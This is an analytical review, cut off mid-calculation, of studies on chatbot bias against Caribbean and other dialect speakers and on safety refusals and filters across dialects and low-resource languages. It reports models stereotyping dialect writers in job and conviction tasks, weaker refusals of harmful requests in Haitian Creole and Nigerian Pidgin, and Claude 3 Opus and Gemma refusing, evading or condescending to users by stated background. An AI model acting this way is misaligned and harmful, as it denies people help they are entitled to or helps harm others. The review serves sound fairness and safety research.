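The one study here with Jamaican text meets only some of these conditions. For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) collected everyday messages in ten varieties of English and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a standard ChatGPT model, answer about 50 from each. Two team members checked the messages and replies for ten distinctive features of each variety. The table shows seven of the varieties, and the half in it comes from averaging the two members' counts.

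| Variety | Features in messages | Features in replies | Retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American | 295 | 230 | 78% |
| Standard British | 291 | 210 | 72% |
| Indian | 73 | 12 | 16% |
| Nigerian | 44 | 5.5 | 13% |
| African American | 63 | 2 | 3% |
| Singaporean | 40 | 1 | 3% |
| Jamaican | 51 | 1 | 2% |

Jamaican had the lowest figure of all ten. Even the single feature is doubtful, since Fleisig and colleagues also report that no Jamaican feature carried over from a message to its reply. About 13 per cent of the Jamaican letters had British spellings, but none of the replies did. American spellings appeared in 1 per cent of the letters and about 23 per cent of the replies. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that the amount of training text matters, because GPT-3.5 imitated Nigerian and Indian English more often than Jamaican, and both have many more speakers.

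The 78 per cent for American English is high partly because its ten features include the verb *be* where standard grammar requires it and the *-s* in *she eats*, which any reply in standard English will contain. The table therefore shows that GPT-3.5 answered nearly everyone in standard English. Some Jamaicans may want standard English replies, at least for a formal letter.

The ratings are more worrying. Native speakers of each variety scored replies from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Compared with replies to the two standard varieties, GPT-3.5's ordinary replies to the other eight had worse average ratings:

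| Quality | Average gap for the eight varieties | Jamaican |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demeaning content | 25% worse | Among the two worst, with Indian |
| Stereotyping | 19% worse | Worse than standard, but not among the worst |
| Condescension | 15% worse | Among the worst, with Singaporean |
| Comprehension | 9% worse | No separate comparison in words |

The paper plots the Jamaican ratings on a chart without printing their values, so the last column gives the paper's verbal descriptions of them. Jamaican raters also found the replies less formal than any other group did. Across the eight varieties, raters judged replies 10 per cent more respectful than replies to standard English, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that raters may hear standard English itself as respectful.

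Dialect alone may not explain these gaps. The American and British messages were Reddit posts about cities, whereas the Jamaican ones were personal letters. Each group of raters judged only replies to its own variety, and a Jamaican may use a five-point scale for condescension differently from an American. The ranking is also based on a few dozen ordinary replies per variety. The study is good evidence that Jamaican readers found some of ChatGPT's replies demeaning, but weaker evidence that the same letters written in American English would have got better replies.

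### Asking the model to imitate the dialect

As a possible remedy, Fleisig and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to match the sender's dialect, formality and tone. Across the eight non-standard varieties, ratings for comprehension fell by 6 per cent and ratings for stereotyping rose by 10 per cent. The replies were also less formal. The paper shows the change for Jamaican only in a chart.

Given the same instruction to imitate, GPT-4, the stronger model, scored 10 per cent higher than GPT-3.5 on comprehension, and its replies were warmer and friendlier. But stereotyping rose by another 14 per cent for the eight non-standard varieties and by 39 per cent for standard American and British English. The gap between standard and non-standard varieties therefore narrowed mainly because stereotyping increased more for the standard ones. A Singaporean rater called the Singlish in one reply "super exaggerated".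 The team did not test GPT-4 without the instruction to imitate, so these results do not show how it would normally have answered a Jamaican.

### Whether the Jamaican letters are creole

The letters came from the International Corpus of English, whose Jamaican part is in Jamaican English. Deuber (2014) used the Jamaican and Trinidadian data to study how educated speakers vary between standard and more informal speech, a range that forms the upper part of the creole continuum.

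The ten features that Fleisig and colleagues counted also suggest that the letters contained little creole. They include a missing *-ed*, as in "my friend who use to live", a missing article and the verb form in "He don't know". None is specific to the basilect, as *a* before a verb, *weh* for "that" and *fi* for "to" are. The letters contain only about one of the ten features each. But one Jamaican rater was impressed that ChatGPT could understand so much Patois, so some letters may have contained more creole than the list suggests.

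Most of the material is evidently Jamaican English with some creole influence. The ratings are direct evidence of how Jamaican readers experience a chatbot, although the recruitment site was unavailable in Jamaica, so the raters lived abroad. The ratings don't measure how a chatbot answers a message in deep Patois. Its replies might be worse, because the model interprets less of the message correctly, or more neutral, because it identifies Patois as a separate language.

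### Jobs and convictions

Unlike Fleisig and colleagues, who studied how a model responds to the person who wrote a message, Hofmann and colleagues studied what it infers about that person. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English translations. They also used a second set of unrelated tweets in each variety, because real applicants rarely say the same things. Both sets gave broadly similar results. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

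GPT-2 and two other older models associated African American English most strongly with adjectives such as *ignorant*, *lazy* and *stupid*. Americans had chosen the same three words to describe African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. The researchers scored occupations in the same way. Professor and psychologist were among the occupations least associated with the dialect, while cook and guard were among the most associated. In their regression, an occupation about 10 per cent more probable after the dialect text ranked roughly 0.8 points lower on a nine-point prestige scale. The association explained only about a fifth of the variation in prestige.

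In another experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on a single tweet unrelated to any crime. They convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. When sentencing a convicted murderer to death or life imprisonment, they chose death 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. This artificial setting gave the models no legitimate basis for a decision, so the experiment shows that dialect can change a decision, but not how much it would matter alongside real evidence.

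The models typically responded quite differently when a prompt mentioned race explicitly. When the prompt called a person Black, GPT-4 produced only favourable adjectives, such as *brilliant*. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives for Black people improved from 0.22 to 1.05. Those for speakers of African American English went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. The proposed explanation, that common preference datasets lacked examples that would teach a model to treat the two varieties equally, is plausible, but one pair of models is weak evidence. The people who supplied the preferences had presumably objected to open racism but seldom had a chance to object to prejudice against a dialect.

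### Seven German dialects

Race could explain all the results so far, since the dialect identifies a racial group. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested varieties for which this explanation is much less convincing. They took 350 Wikipedia passages in seven varieties, including Bavarian, Low German, North Frisian and Saterfrisian. The last two are usually classed as separate languages, as creoles are. GPT-4o translated each passage into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations.

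Ten models, nine of them open and one OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, read a dialect passage and its translation as the work of two writers. They then had to assign each of ten adjectives to one writer. The score for a trait such as education is:

bias = (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the dialect writer's that fit) − 1

If four of the five adjectives given to each writer fit the stereotype, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Random assignment gives about 0, and a perfect match gives 1. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for education, so it labeled the dialect writer uneducated every time.

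In the second task, models had to decide, for example, which writer should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. GPT-5 Mini made the stereotypical choice on education about 96 per cent of the time. Some other choices are less damning, such as placing dialect speakers in the countryside, which may be a reasonable guess because they are more common outside Germany's cities. But nothing in a translated encyclopaedia article suggests that its author lacks schooling.

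Bui and colleagues also compared the standard passages with copies in which they had randomly changed about half the words. The models rated the dialect more negatively than the altered text on nearly every trait. Hofmann and colleagues likewise found that random errors did not adequately explain the stereotypes about African American English. If a model only mistook Patois for bad typing, better spelling data might fix the problem, but these controls suggest that this mistake is not the only cause.

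Both teams found that larger models were generally more biased against dialect speakers than smaller ones. Naming a race made the models more favourable in Hofmann and colleagues' tests, but in the German study, naming a dialect usually made them less favourable than showing a passage in that dialect. A developer who tells the model that a user speaks Patois, intending to help, could therefore make its judgments worse.

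### Newer models

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models early in 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts that had the same content in standard and African American English. The gaps below are differences in the share of yes answers, averaged over all the models.

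| Question | Gap for African American English | Models with a gap in this direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional tone? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The first row exaggerates the problem, since many speakers of a dialect would themselves call it unsuitable for an office. Intelligence and hireability are better tests of prejudice. Törnberg also changed only the name in otherwise identical biographies, and all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable. Developers seem to have corrected the discrimination that auditors can most easily check for.

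Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found more modest results with real tweets in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They gave three models the same 2,019 pairs that Hofmann and colleagues had used and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet alone, most of the gaps were small to moderate. The average difference in articulateness was 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, but the difference in determination was negligible. When the models saw both versions together, the gaps usually grew, by about half on average for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Bui and colleagues always showed the two writers together, which may be one reason their scores are so close to the maximum. A company that uses a model to rank applicants against one another would therefore risk more bias than one that has it rate each applicant alone.

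Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. Even when the model rated each tweet on its own, the training narrowed the gaps on some traits and widened them on others.

It is unclear whether the bias has shrunk. None of these newer studies repeats Hofmann and colleagues' job and trial experiments on current models, and answers to a yes-or-no question cannot be converted into their scores. Törnberg's newest models came out in 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The 2026 results do show that the bias kept the same direction across several generations of models from different companies. Larger models did worse in both studies that compared sizes, so there is little reason to expect greater capability to remove the bias without training aimed at dialect.

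### The objection about synthetic dialect

Törnberg built the African American English texts by rule, adding features from a published list. Sceptics could object that nobody uses so many features in one sentence and that the models are reacting to a parody. Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotypes in response to texts with more dialect features, which gives this objection some support. Törnberg's gaps were also larger than those found for real tweets, which is consistent with the objection, although the two studies addressed different questions.

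The bias also appears with real tweets and with dialect articles that people wrote for Wikipedia, so the objection cannot explain it away. Synthetic text may even hide part of the bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) argues that such text misses features found in real writing. Synthetic dialect can therefore overuse the features on the list and underuse others. In the study's opening example, a real tweet begins "But I ain't doing no dishes", and five of six models preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

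It is reasonable to conclude that the existence of the bias is well established but its size is not. To measure how much machine-written dialect distorts the results, researchers would have to give models two versions of the same sentences, one written by a native speaker and one by a machine. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) recommends this comparison because its Nigerian sentences were written by a language model and then checked by two native speakers of Nigerian English.

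### From these varieties to Caribbean creoles

Abdullah and Orji's study is the closest parallel to the Caribbean, because Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English are spoken in the same country, as Patois and Jamaican Standard English are, and many people dismiss the Pidgin as broken English. The researchers took 260 tweets in African American English, with versions in standard American English and the two Nigerian varieties, and measured how strongly ten open models associated each version with adjectives describing a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate.

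They conclude that the models penalise the Pidgin most severely. Their own averages suggest otherwise, because the Pidgin made favourable adjectives more probable too. Subtracting the average score for favourable adjectives from the average for unfavourable ones gives a net penalty, where a negative number means that the models favoured the variety over standard American English:

| Setting | African American English | Nigerian Pidgin | Nigerian Standard English |
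| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| Neighbour | 0.31 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| Roommate | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.20 |

By this measure, the penalty for Pidgin is small. The models associated both *loud* and *quiet* more strongly with its speakers, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. The Pidgin sentences were also much harder for the models to predict than the standard ones. In some settings, trivial changes, such as whether a person likes red or blue, moved the scores nearly as much as dialect did. Nigerian Standard English still had an advantage over Pidgin in all three settings.

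If the same holds in Jamaica, a person who writes Jamaican Standard English should face little or no penalty, and the penalty should grow as the writing moves towards Patois. It may be largest for the mesolect, though. A model can interpret "Me a eat di food weh dem gi mi" well enough to rate the speaker, and the sentence is close enough to English to look like a failed attempt at it. This is a guess, but researchers could easily test it with sets like the three versions of that sentence from *JamPatoisNLI*.

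The link between standard language and good jobs probably carries over as well, because it exists in Jamaica too. Irvine-Sobers reports in *The acrolect in Jamaica* that companies there require Jamaican Standard English for managerial and customer-facing posts. A model could therefore learn a bias against Patois from Jamaican text as well as American text. Jamaican judges might also mark down an applicant who writes in Patois, so recruiting them to supply preference data would not necessarily remove the bias.

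The particular stereotypes are less likely to carry over. In Abdullah and Orji's tests, the adjectives that rose most for Pidgin speakers included *corrupt* and *foreign*, while those for African American English included *shady* and *unstable*. Nobody can predict from either list what a model would assume about a Jamaican, and the conviction rates in Hofmann and colleagues' trials reflect American stereotypes about race and crime. A model might also fail to tell Trinidadian from Jamaican and apply the same assumptions to both.

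A model may give the writer of a Guyanese sentence a low rating for articulateness simply because it cannot interpret the phonemic Cave-GLU spelling. The same sentence in a spelling closer to English might instead trigger a social stereotype. A matched test in Guyanese would therefore need both spellings, and a check that the model had interpreted each one correctly, before researchers could attribute the result to prejudice.

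## Refusals and safety filters across dialects and languages

A chatbot can associate Patois with a lack of schooling and still answer every question a Patois speaker asks, so measuring refusals requires a separate test. Such tests exist for at least two Caribbean creoles. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how ten models responded to harmful requests in Haitian Creole. *Not Safe for All* reports the error rates of three filters on Jamaican prompts for image generators. A brief search found no similar tests for Papiamentu/o or Guyanese Creole.

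### Two error rates

A wrongful refusal affects someone with an ordinary question, such as how to get rid of rats in a kitchen. A missed harm mostly affects other people, such as the target of a threatening message. Each error has its own rate:

wrongful refusal rate = harmless requests refused or blocked / all harmless requests

missed harm rate = harmful requests answered or passed / all harmful requests

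Suppose three filters each check the same 100 messages in Patois, of which 90 are harmless and 10 are harmful.

| Filter | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful messages passed | Accuracy | Wrongful refusal rate | Missed harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 1 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| C | 10 | 0 | 90% | 11% | 0% |

All three filters are right 90 times out of 100, but filter B achieves this by letting everything through. A company that compared them on accuracy alone would have no reason to avoid filter B.

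A chatbot's reply may neither refuse a request nor help with it. If a model answers a harmful request in Haitian Creole with garbled text, a test that counts only harmful answers will record a success, even though the model will probably also garble its answer to a harmless question, such as one about a child's fever.

### Harmful requests in Haitian Creole

Nawal and colleagues gave each model a tool for opening web pages and sent it 296 harmful requests, each of which named a page. The model could decline to open the page, or open it and then refuse to help. GPT-4o judged whether the final answers were harmful.

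The table covers the six larger models. Each figure in the last two columns is the share of requests for which a model opened the page, multiplied by the share of the resulting answers that GPT-4o judged harmful.

| Model | Opened page, English | Opened page, Haitian Creole | Harmful answer, English | Harmful answer, Haitian Creole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 74% | 9% | 27% |
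| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 66% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 100% | 29% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 79% | 22% | 48% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 32% | 43% | 11% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 35% | 26% | 27% |

The average rate of harmful answers from the four commercial models, in the first four rows, rose from 18 to 36 per cent. All ten models opened the page more often in Haitian Creole, but the increase for Gemma 4 was very small, so a large loss of caution is evidently avoidable. The commercial models also used the web more often in Haitian Creole when a harmful request did not name a page.

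The averages combine very different rates for different subjects. Eighty of the requests were for copyrighted text, and the models opened the page for 88 per cent of those even in English. For harassment and bullying, they opened it 8 per cent of the time in English and 66 per cent in Haitian Creole. Other Haitians are presumably the most exposed to this gap, since someone who asks in Haitian Creole for help harassing a person is probably targeting a Haitian.

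Nawal and colleagues used harmless requests to summarise the same pages to check whether the models simply open pages more readily when a request isn't in English. In Igbo, a Nigerian language that, like Haitian Creole, has little text online, the commercial models opened the page for about 95 per cent of harmless requests, the same as in English. For harmful requests, the figure rose from 39 per cent in English to 73 per cent in Igbo, so the models were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo. Because the study didn't include harmless requests in Haitian Creole, it can't show how often the models wrongly refuse Haitian users.

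Language models also did most of the checking. One translated the requests into Haitian Creole, and another rated 97 per cent of the translations as keeping both the meaning and the harmful intent. No native speaker checked the Haitian translations or the labels on the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, used as a second judge, gave the same label as GPT-4o to 85 per cent of a set of Haitian answers and labelled fewer of them harmful. The page-opening rates are more reliable because they don't depend on a judge. All four commercial models date from 2025, and newer versions may behave differently.

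### Filters on Jamaican prompts

*Not Safe for All* used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless image prompts in Jamaican and four other varieties. It then ran them through three safety filters: NSFW-T, an open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a set of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's Moderation API, which developers use to screen text.

| Filter | Error | Standard English | Jamaican | African American English |
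| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSFW-T | Harmless prompts blocked | 15.6% | 8.0% | 32.4% |
| NSFW-T | Harmful prompts passed | 28.4% | 26.8% | 11.9% |
| LatentGuard | Harmless prompts blocked | 3.8% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| LatentGuard | Harmful prompts passed | 62.7% | 58.3% | 47.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Harmless prompts blocked | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Harmful prompts passed | 70.0% | 74.6% | 73.1% |

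NSFW-T wrongly blocked fewer harmless requests and missed fewer harmful ones in Jamaican than in standard English. LatentGuard blocked more harmless and harmful requests in Jamaican, while OpenAI's filter missed more harmful ones. In African American English, NSFW-T's rate of wrongful blocking was double its rate in standard English. It scored a request for a black and white photograph of an unmade bed at 0.07 for toxicity in standard English and 0.69 in African American English, and it blocks anything above 0.5. NSFW-T's wrongful blocking therefore fell in Jamaican but rose in African American English, so a filter's results for one variety may not predict its results for a comparable one.

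As a control, the team added random typing errors to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did, by an automatic measure of similarity. OpenAI's filter missed 2.8 points more harm with the typing errors alone, compared with 4.6 points more with Jamaican. More than half of the increase for Jamaican may therefore not be specific to Jamaican.

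A fourth system, PromptGuard, steers the image generator away from harmful content instead of blocking the prompt. With PromptGuard, the image differed greatly from what was requested for 20 per cent of the harmless standard prompts and 47 per cent of the harmless Jamaican ones. One harmless Jamaican prompt, beginning "Likkle gyal siddung a dining table", produced a badly disrupted picture. In such cases the user doesn't get the requested picture, but the measure can't distinguish censorship from an ordinary bad image.

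### Sounding like a group and claiming to belong to it

Those filters process only the text, but a chatbot may also have information about who the user is, from an introduction or its memory of earlier conversations. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tried to separate the effect of sounding like a member of a group from the effect of claiming to be one. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. They used six versions of the instruction. Three introduced the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who works as a sales executive, two gave no introduction but were in African American English or Singlish, and the last was in plain English. The experiment produced over 24,000 responses.

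Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of these were outright refusals. In the other 1,705 it evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt.

| Instruction to Gemma | Evasions | Share of the 2,219 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User introduced as a Black man | 630 | 28.4% |
| African American English, no introduction | 116 | 5.2% |
| Plain English, no introduction | 95 | 4.3% |
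| Singlish, no introduction | 16 | 0.7% |

Haq and Saldías's results show that Gemma was far less likely to do the task for a man who said he was Black. They also conclude that dialect lowers refusals almost to zero, but this holds mainly in comparison with prompts that state the user's identity. Compared with plain English, African American English drew slightly more evasions, and only Singlish drew fewer. Each condition had just one wording, so the low figure for Singlish may be due to that wording ("Eh, I need help with this leh" and so on) rather than the dialect.

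The study has other limits that matter for creole speakers. Its dialect text was synthetic, drafted with a language model's help and checked against linguistic descriptions. Only the instruction was in dialect, and the sentence to complete was in standard English. None of the tasks was a harmful request, so the study measured wrongful refusals, not whether dialect makes a model help with something dangerous.

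Haq and Saldías did find that the models were blunter when the instruction was in dialect. When asked about the former US congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., the models gave mostly vague answers to users introduced as Black or Singaporean, with phrases such as "legal trouble", but mentioned his conviction for corruption when the instruction was in dialect. Across all topics, the dialect answers were slightly more negative. Haq and Saldías treat this as a loss of protection, although many users would prefer the franker answer.

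Stating a background also put some users at a disadvantage in MIT research on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, which are much older models. As MIT News (2026) reports in *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*, the team put a short biography of the user before questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11 per cent of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. The team found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7 per cent of refusals to less educated users and under 1 per cent of refusals to highly educated ones. Some refusals imitated broken English. Claude also withheld answers about anatomy, nuclear power and historical events from less educated users from Iran or Russia, although it answered the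 same questions correctly for others.

The matched-guise experiments found that models infer a lack of education from dialect, even when the writer states nothing about their schooling. If a model acted on that inference as Claude 3 Opus acted on the biographies, it would refuse users who write in Patois more often. Gemma's results show little sign of this, since African American English raised evasions by only about one percentage point. For a Guyanese user, a chatbot's stored note about their nationality or schooling could affect refusals more than the Creolese in their message.

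### Somali and other African languages

A small test in Somali shows that a fall in refusals can mean different things. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) gave four small open models 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali. The last column comes from a separate set of 50 harmless Somali requests.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Harmful help in Somali | Unclear reply in Somali | Harmless Somali requests refused |
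| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 12% |

Aya's refusals of harmful requests nearly disappeared in Somali, but it gave harmful help only 4 times, compared with 17 in English, because most of its Somali replies were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. It refused a third of the harmless Somali requests and gave a helpful answer to 2 per cent of them, so a Somali speaker would find it more useless than dangerous. Gemma's failures were more serious because it wrote the best Somali of the four models, and nine of its ten harmful answers were coherent.

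*AFRIGUARD*, by Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), covers ten African languages, none of them a creole, with about 1,000 test requests in each. Grok 3, a model from xAI, generated scenarios set in the relevant countries, with harmless and harmful requests for each. Native speakers labelled the requests and corrected machine translations of them.

The team's judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how well each model handled risk and how good its language was, from 0 to 100:

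| Model | Handling of risk, English | Handling of risk, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

Llama often failed to help with a harmful request only because its reply made no sense, as in Somali. GPT-5.6 Luna lost just two points for safety, although the judge was another OpenAI model and may have favoured it. Luna's result is the best reason to expect newer commercial models to do better in Haitian Creole than the 2025 models that Nawal and colleagues tested.

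Azime and colleagues found that dedicated filters did much worse than the strongest chatbots. Nearly half of the filters scored 53 or less out of 100 at sorting harmless from harmful requests in the African languages, where guessing would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while the other filters tended to flag harmless requests. *Not Safe for All* also found both kinds of error for Jamaican. A developer in Port-au-Prince who adds an off-the-shelf filter would have to test it to know which error to expect.

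### Nigerian Pidgin

Nigerian Pidgin is a closer match for Jamaican and Guyanese because most of its vocabulary also comes from English. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares it with Yoruba, an unrelated language also spoken in Nigeria. The table shows how the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response in each language differed from the share in English.

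| Model | Nigerian Pidgin | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +12 points | −23 points |
| Qwen3 32B | +15 points | −12 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1 point | −7 points |

Llama 3.3 70B's rate of harmful responses was also 15 points higher in Pidgin. The paper attributes the drops in harmful responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 in Yoruba to poor comprehension of the language rather than greater safety.

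An English-lexifier creole may therefore be close enough to English for a model to understand a harmful request, yet different enough to weaken the refusal. If so, a small model that produces nonsense in Somali might give usable harmful answers in Patois. Gemini's result shows that this is avoidable, but its wrongful refusals in Pidgin would need to be just as low for it to be both safe and useful there.

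### Why refusals change with the language

One explanation is that refusals depend on particular English words. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) provides the clearest support. It tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 4,900 sentence openings about social groups, such as what members of a group are known for, in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 in English, including 104 about race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili. It refused 17.8 per cent of the openings that contained "Black person". Gemini refused none in either language.

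Google Translate produced the Swahili, and native speakers found systematic errors in it, but errors in some words are unlikely to have removed every refusal. Some of the English refusals may have been justified, because openings of this kind invite stereotypes. GPT-5.2's completions about race contained a stereotype 39 per cent of the time in English and 51 per cent in Swahili. Some of the extra stereotypes in Swahili may come from openings that the model refused to complete in English.

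Nawal and colleagues found another sign that English wording matters. Their instructions to the models included a reminder to consider whether each request was safe. When they translated the instructions and the tool description into the user's language, the commercial models opened the page for 6 to 12 percentage points more of the harmful requests. They tried this in four languages, but not in Haitian Creole. A Haitian developer who translates an app's instructions should still retest the app.

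Poor comprehension explains a different part of the evidence. Nawal and colleagues asked the models to summarise the aim of each request in English. The four smallest models summarised 99 per cent of the English requests correctly, but only 10 to 48 per cent in the four languages with the least text, which included Haitian Creole. The larger models managed 60 to 95 per cent. A model that doesn't understand a request can neither refuse it for the right reason nor help much with it, which fits the Somali results. Poor comprehension does not explain why GPT-4.1 gave more harmful help in Haitian Creole than in English, since such help requires some understanding.

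For the larger models, a better explanation is that they learned to refuse mostly from English examples, and that this behaviour carries over only partly to other languages. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites earlier work in which training on human preferences cut harmful output by about 45 per cent in languages with plenty of text but by only 20 per cent in those with little. The dependence on English words may be an extreme case, in which refusal is tied to the wording of the training examples.

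The explanations call for different remedies. More Haitian Creole text of any kind should help a model that misunderstands requests, but a model that understands and still complies needs examples of when to refuse in Haitian Creole. Researchers could again tell the two apart by having the model restate each request first. They would also need to test code-switched messages, because many Jamaicans mix languages when they write, and nearly all these experiments kept each request in a single language.

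### Why toxicity classifiers err the other way

Research reviewed in *Not Safe for All* and by Haq and Saldías found that older toxicity classifiers, which platforms use to find offensive posts, flag African American English as offensive too often. These classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled, and they can come to treat a dialect's grammar and vocabulary as signs of offence. A chatbot that learned to refuse from requests in standard English can make the opposite mistake and answer a harmful request in Pidgin, because the wording is less like that of the requests it learned to refuse, even if the meaning is the same.

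Over-flagging may also have causes other than biased labels. *Not Safe for All* trained a filter of the same type as NSFW-T on standard English alone. It caught harmful prompts equally well in every variety, but its rates of wrongful blocking on dialect and standard English prompts differed by 11.5 points on average. Its training data contained no dialect prompts, so it can't have learned to link dialect with harmful labels. Presumably the harmless dialect prompts happened to resemble its harmful training examples more than its harmless ones. With other training data, the error could have gone in the opposite direction.

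### Building a filter for a creole

In that experiment, the gap in wrongful blocking fell to about 0.1 points when dialect made up just 1 per cent of the training prompts. That is roughly 40 prompts across five dialects, going by the sizes the paper gives. But GPT-5.4 had written both the training and the test prompts, so the filter only had to learn one model's version of Jamaican. A filter for real users, who spell by ear and move along the creole continuum, would need many more examples.

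Azime and colleagues provide a more realistic example to follow. They trained a safety filter on requests in English and African languages. It has 270 million parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware, and was competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, a general filter over 30 times its size. Most of the cost of a Jamaican or Haitian Creole version would probably come from the data.

Singapore already has a filter for Singlish. Foo and Khoo (2024), of the government technology agency GovTech, built LionGuard, a moderation classifier trained and tested on Singlish text. *Lost in Localization* (2025) presents RabakBench, a Singaporean safety test with over 5,000 examples in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, which people and language models produced together. It grades harmful text by type and severity instead of only marking it unsafe. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026),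 a review of the field, also lists a case study on making models safer in Singlish.

A Jamaican equivalent would need harmless and harmful requests written by native speakers in several spellings. It would also need to report, for each part of the creole continuum, how often the filter blocks harmless requests and how often it lets harmful ones through. The harmless requests should include some that only sound dangerous to an outsider, since a filter is most likely to block those wrongly. Someone would also have to decide which requests count as harmful. Jamaicans may well disagree about whether a filter should block a request to write a violent dancehall lyric, and training the filter on a single label per request would hide that disagreement.

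## Whose judgments enter preference data and reward models

As far as public records show, hardly anyone from the Caribbean has contributed to the preference data that shapes chatbots. These records are limited because companies seldom disclose who compared their chatbots' responses or in what language. Some public datasets give more detail, such as PRISM, which lists the country of birth of nearly every participant.

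### Six participants out of 1,500

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people fill in a survey, chat with 21 language models and rate the replies. They asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values and two about something controversial in their community or country. Every rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

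Six participants came from the Caribbean or Guyana: three from the Dominican Republic and one each from Cuba, Guyana and Jamaica. All six had moved away, and no participant reported living in the region. The Dominican Republic and Cuba are mainly Spanish-speaking, so of the six, probably only the Jamaican and the Guyanese grew up with a creole. Any British, American or Canadian participants from Caribbean families may have too. Nobody came from Haiti, Trinidad, Suriname or the islands where people speak Papiamentu/o.

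Six conversations from one Jamaican would make up less than 0.1 per cent of PRISM's 8,011. That person may have contributed none, since 104 participants completed only the survey. An automatic language identifier labelled about 99 per cent of PRISM's text as English, but it could easily have counted a few lines of Patois as English.

Recruitment explains most of this. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues used Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, to recruit fluent English speakers living in the country where they were born. They opened a separate study in each of the 33 countries where Prolific had such people. All the eligible Africans lived in South Africa, and no participants lived in a Caribbean country. The task also didn't work on phones. Fleisig and colleagues also had trouble recruiting in Jamaica.

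PRISM has 146 participants born in "Latin America and the Caribbean", but 132 of them came from Mexico or Chile, so the regional total hides how few could have come from the Caribbean.

### What a proportional sample would contain

PRISM leans towards Britain and the United States, so an obvious remedy is to sample countries in proportion to their population. For the Caribbean this would change very little. The expected number of people from a country is:

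expected number = sample size × country's population / world population

With a world population of about 8.3 billion, a sample of 1,500 gives:

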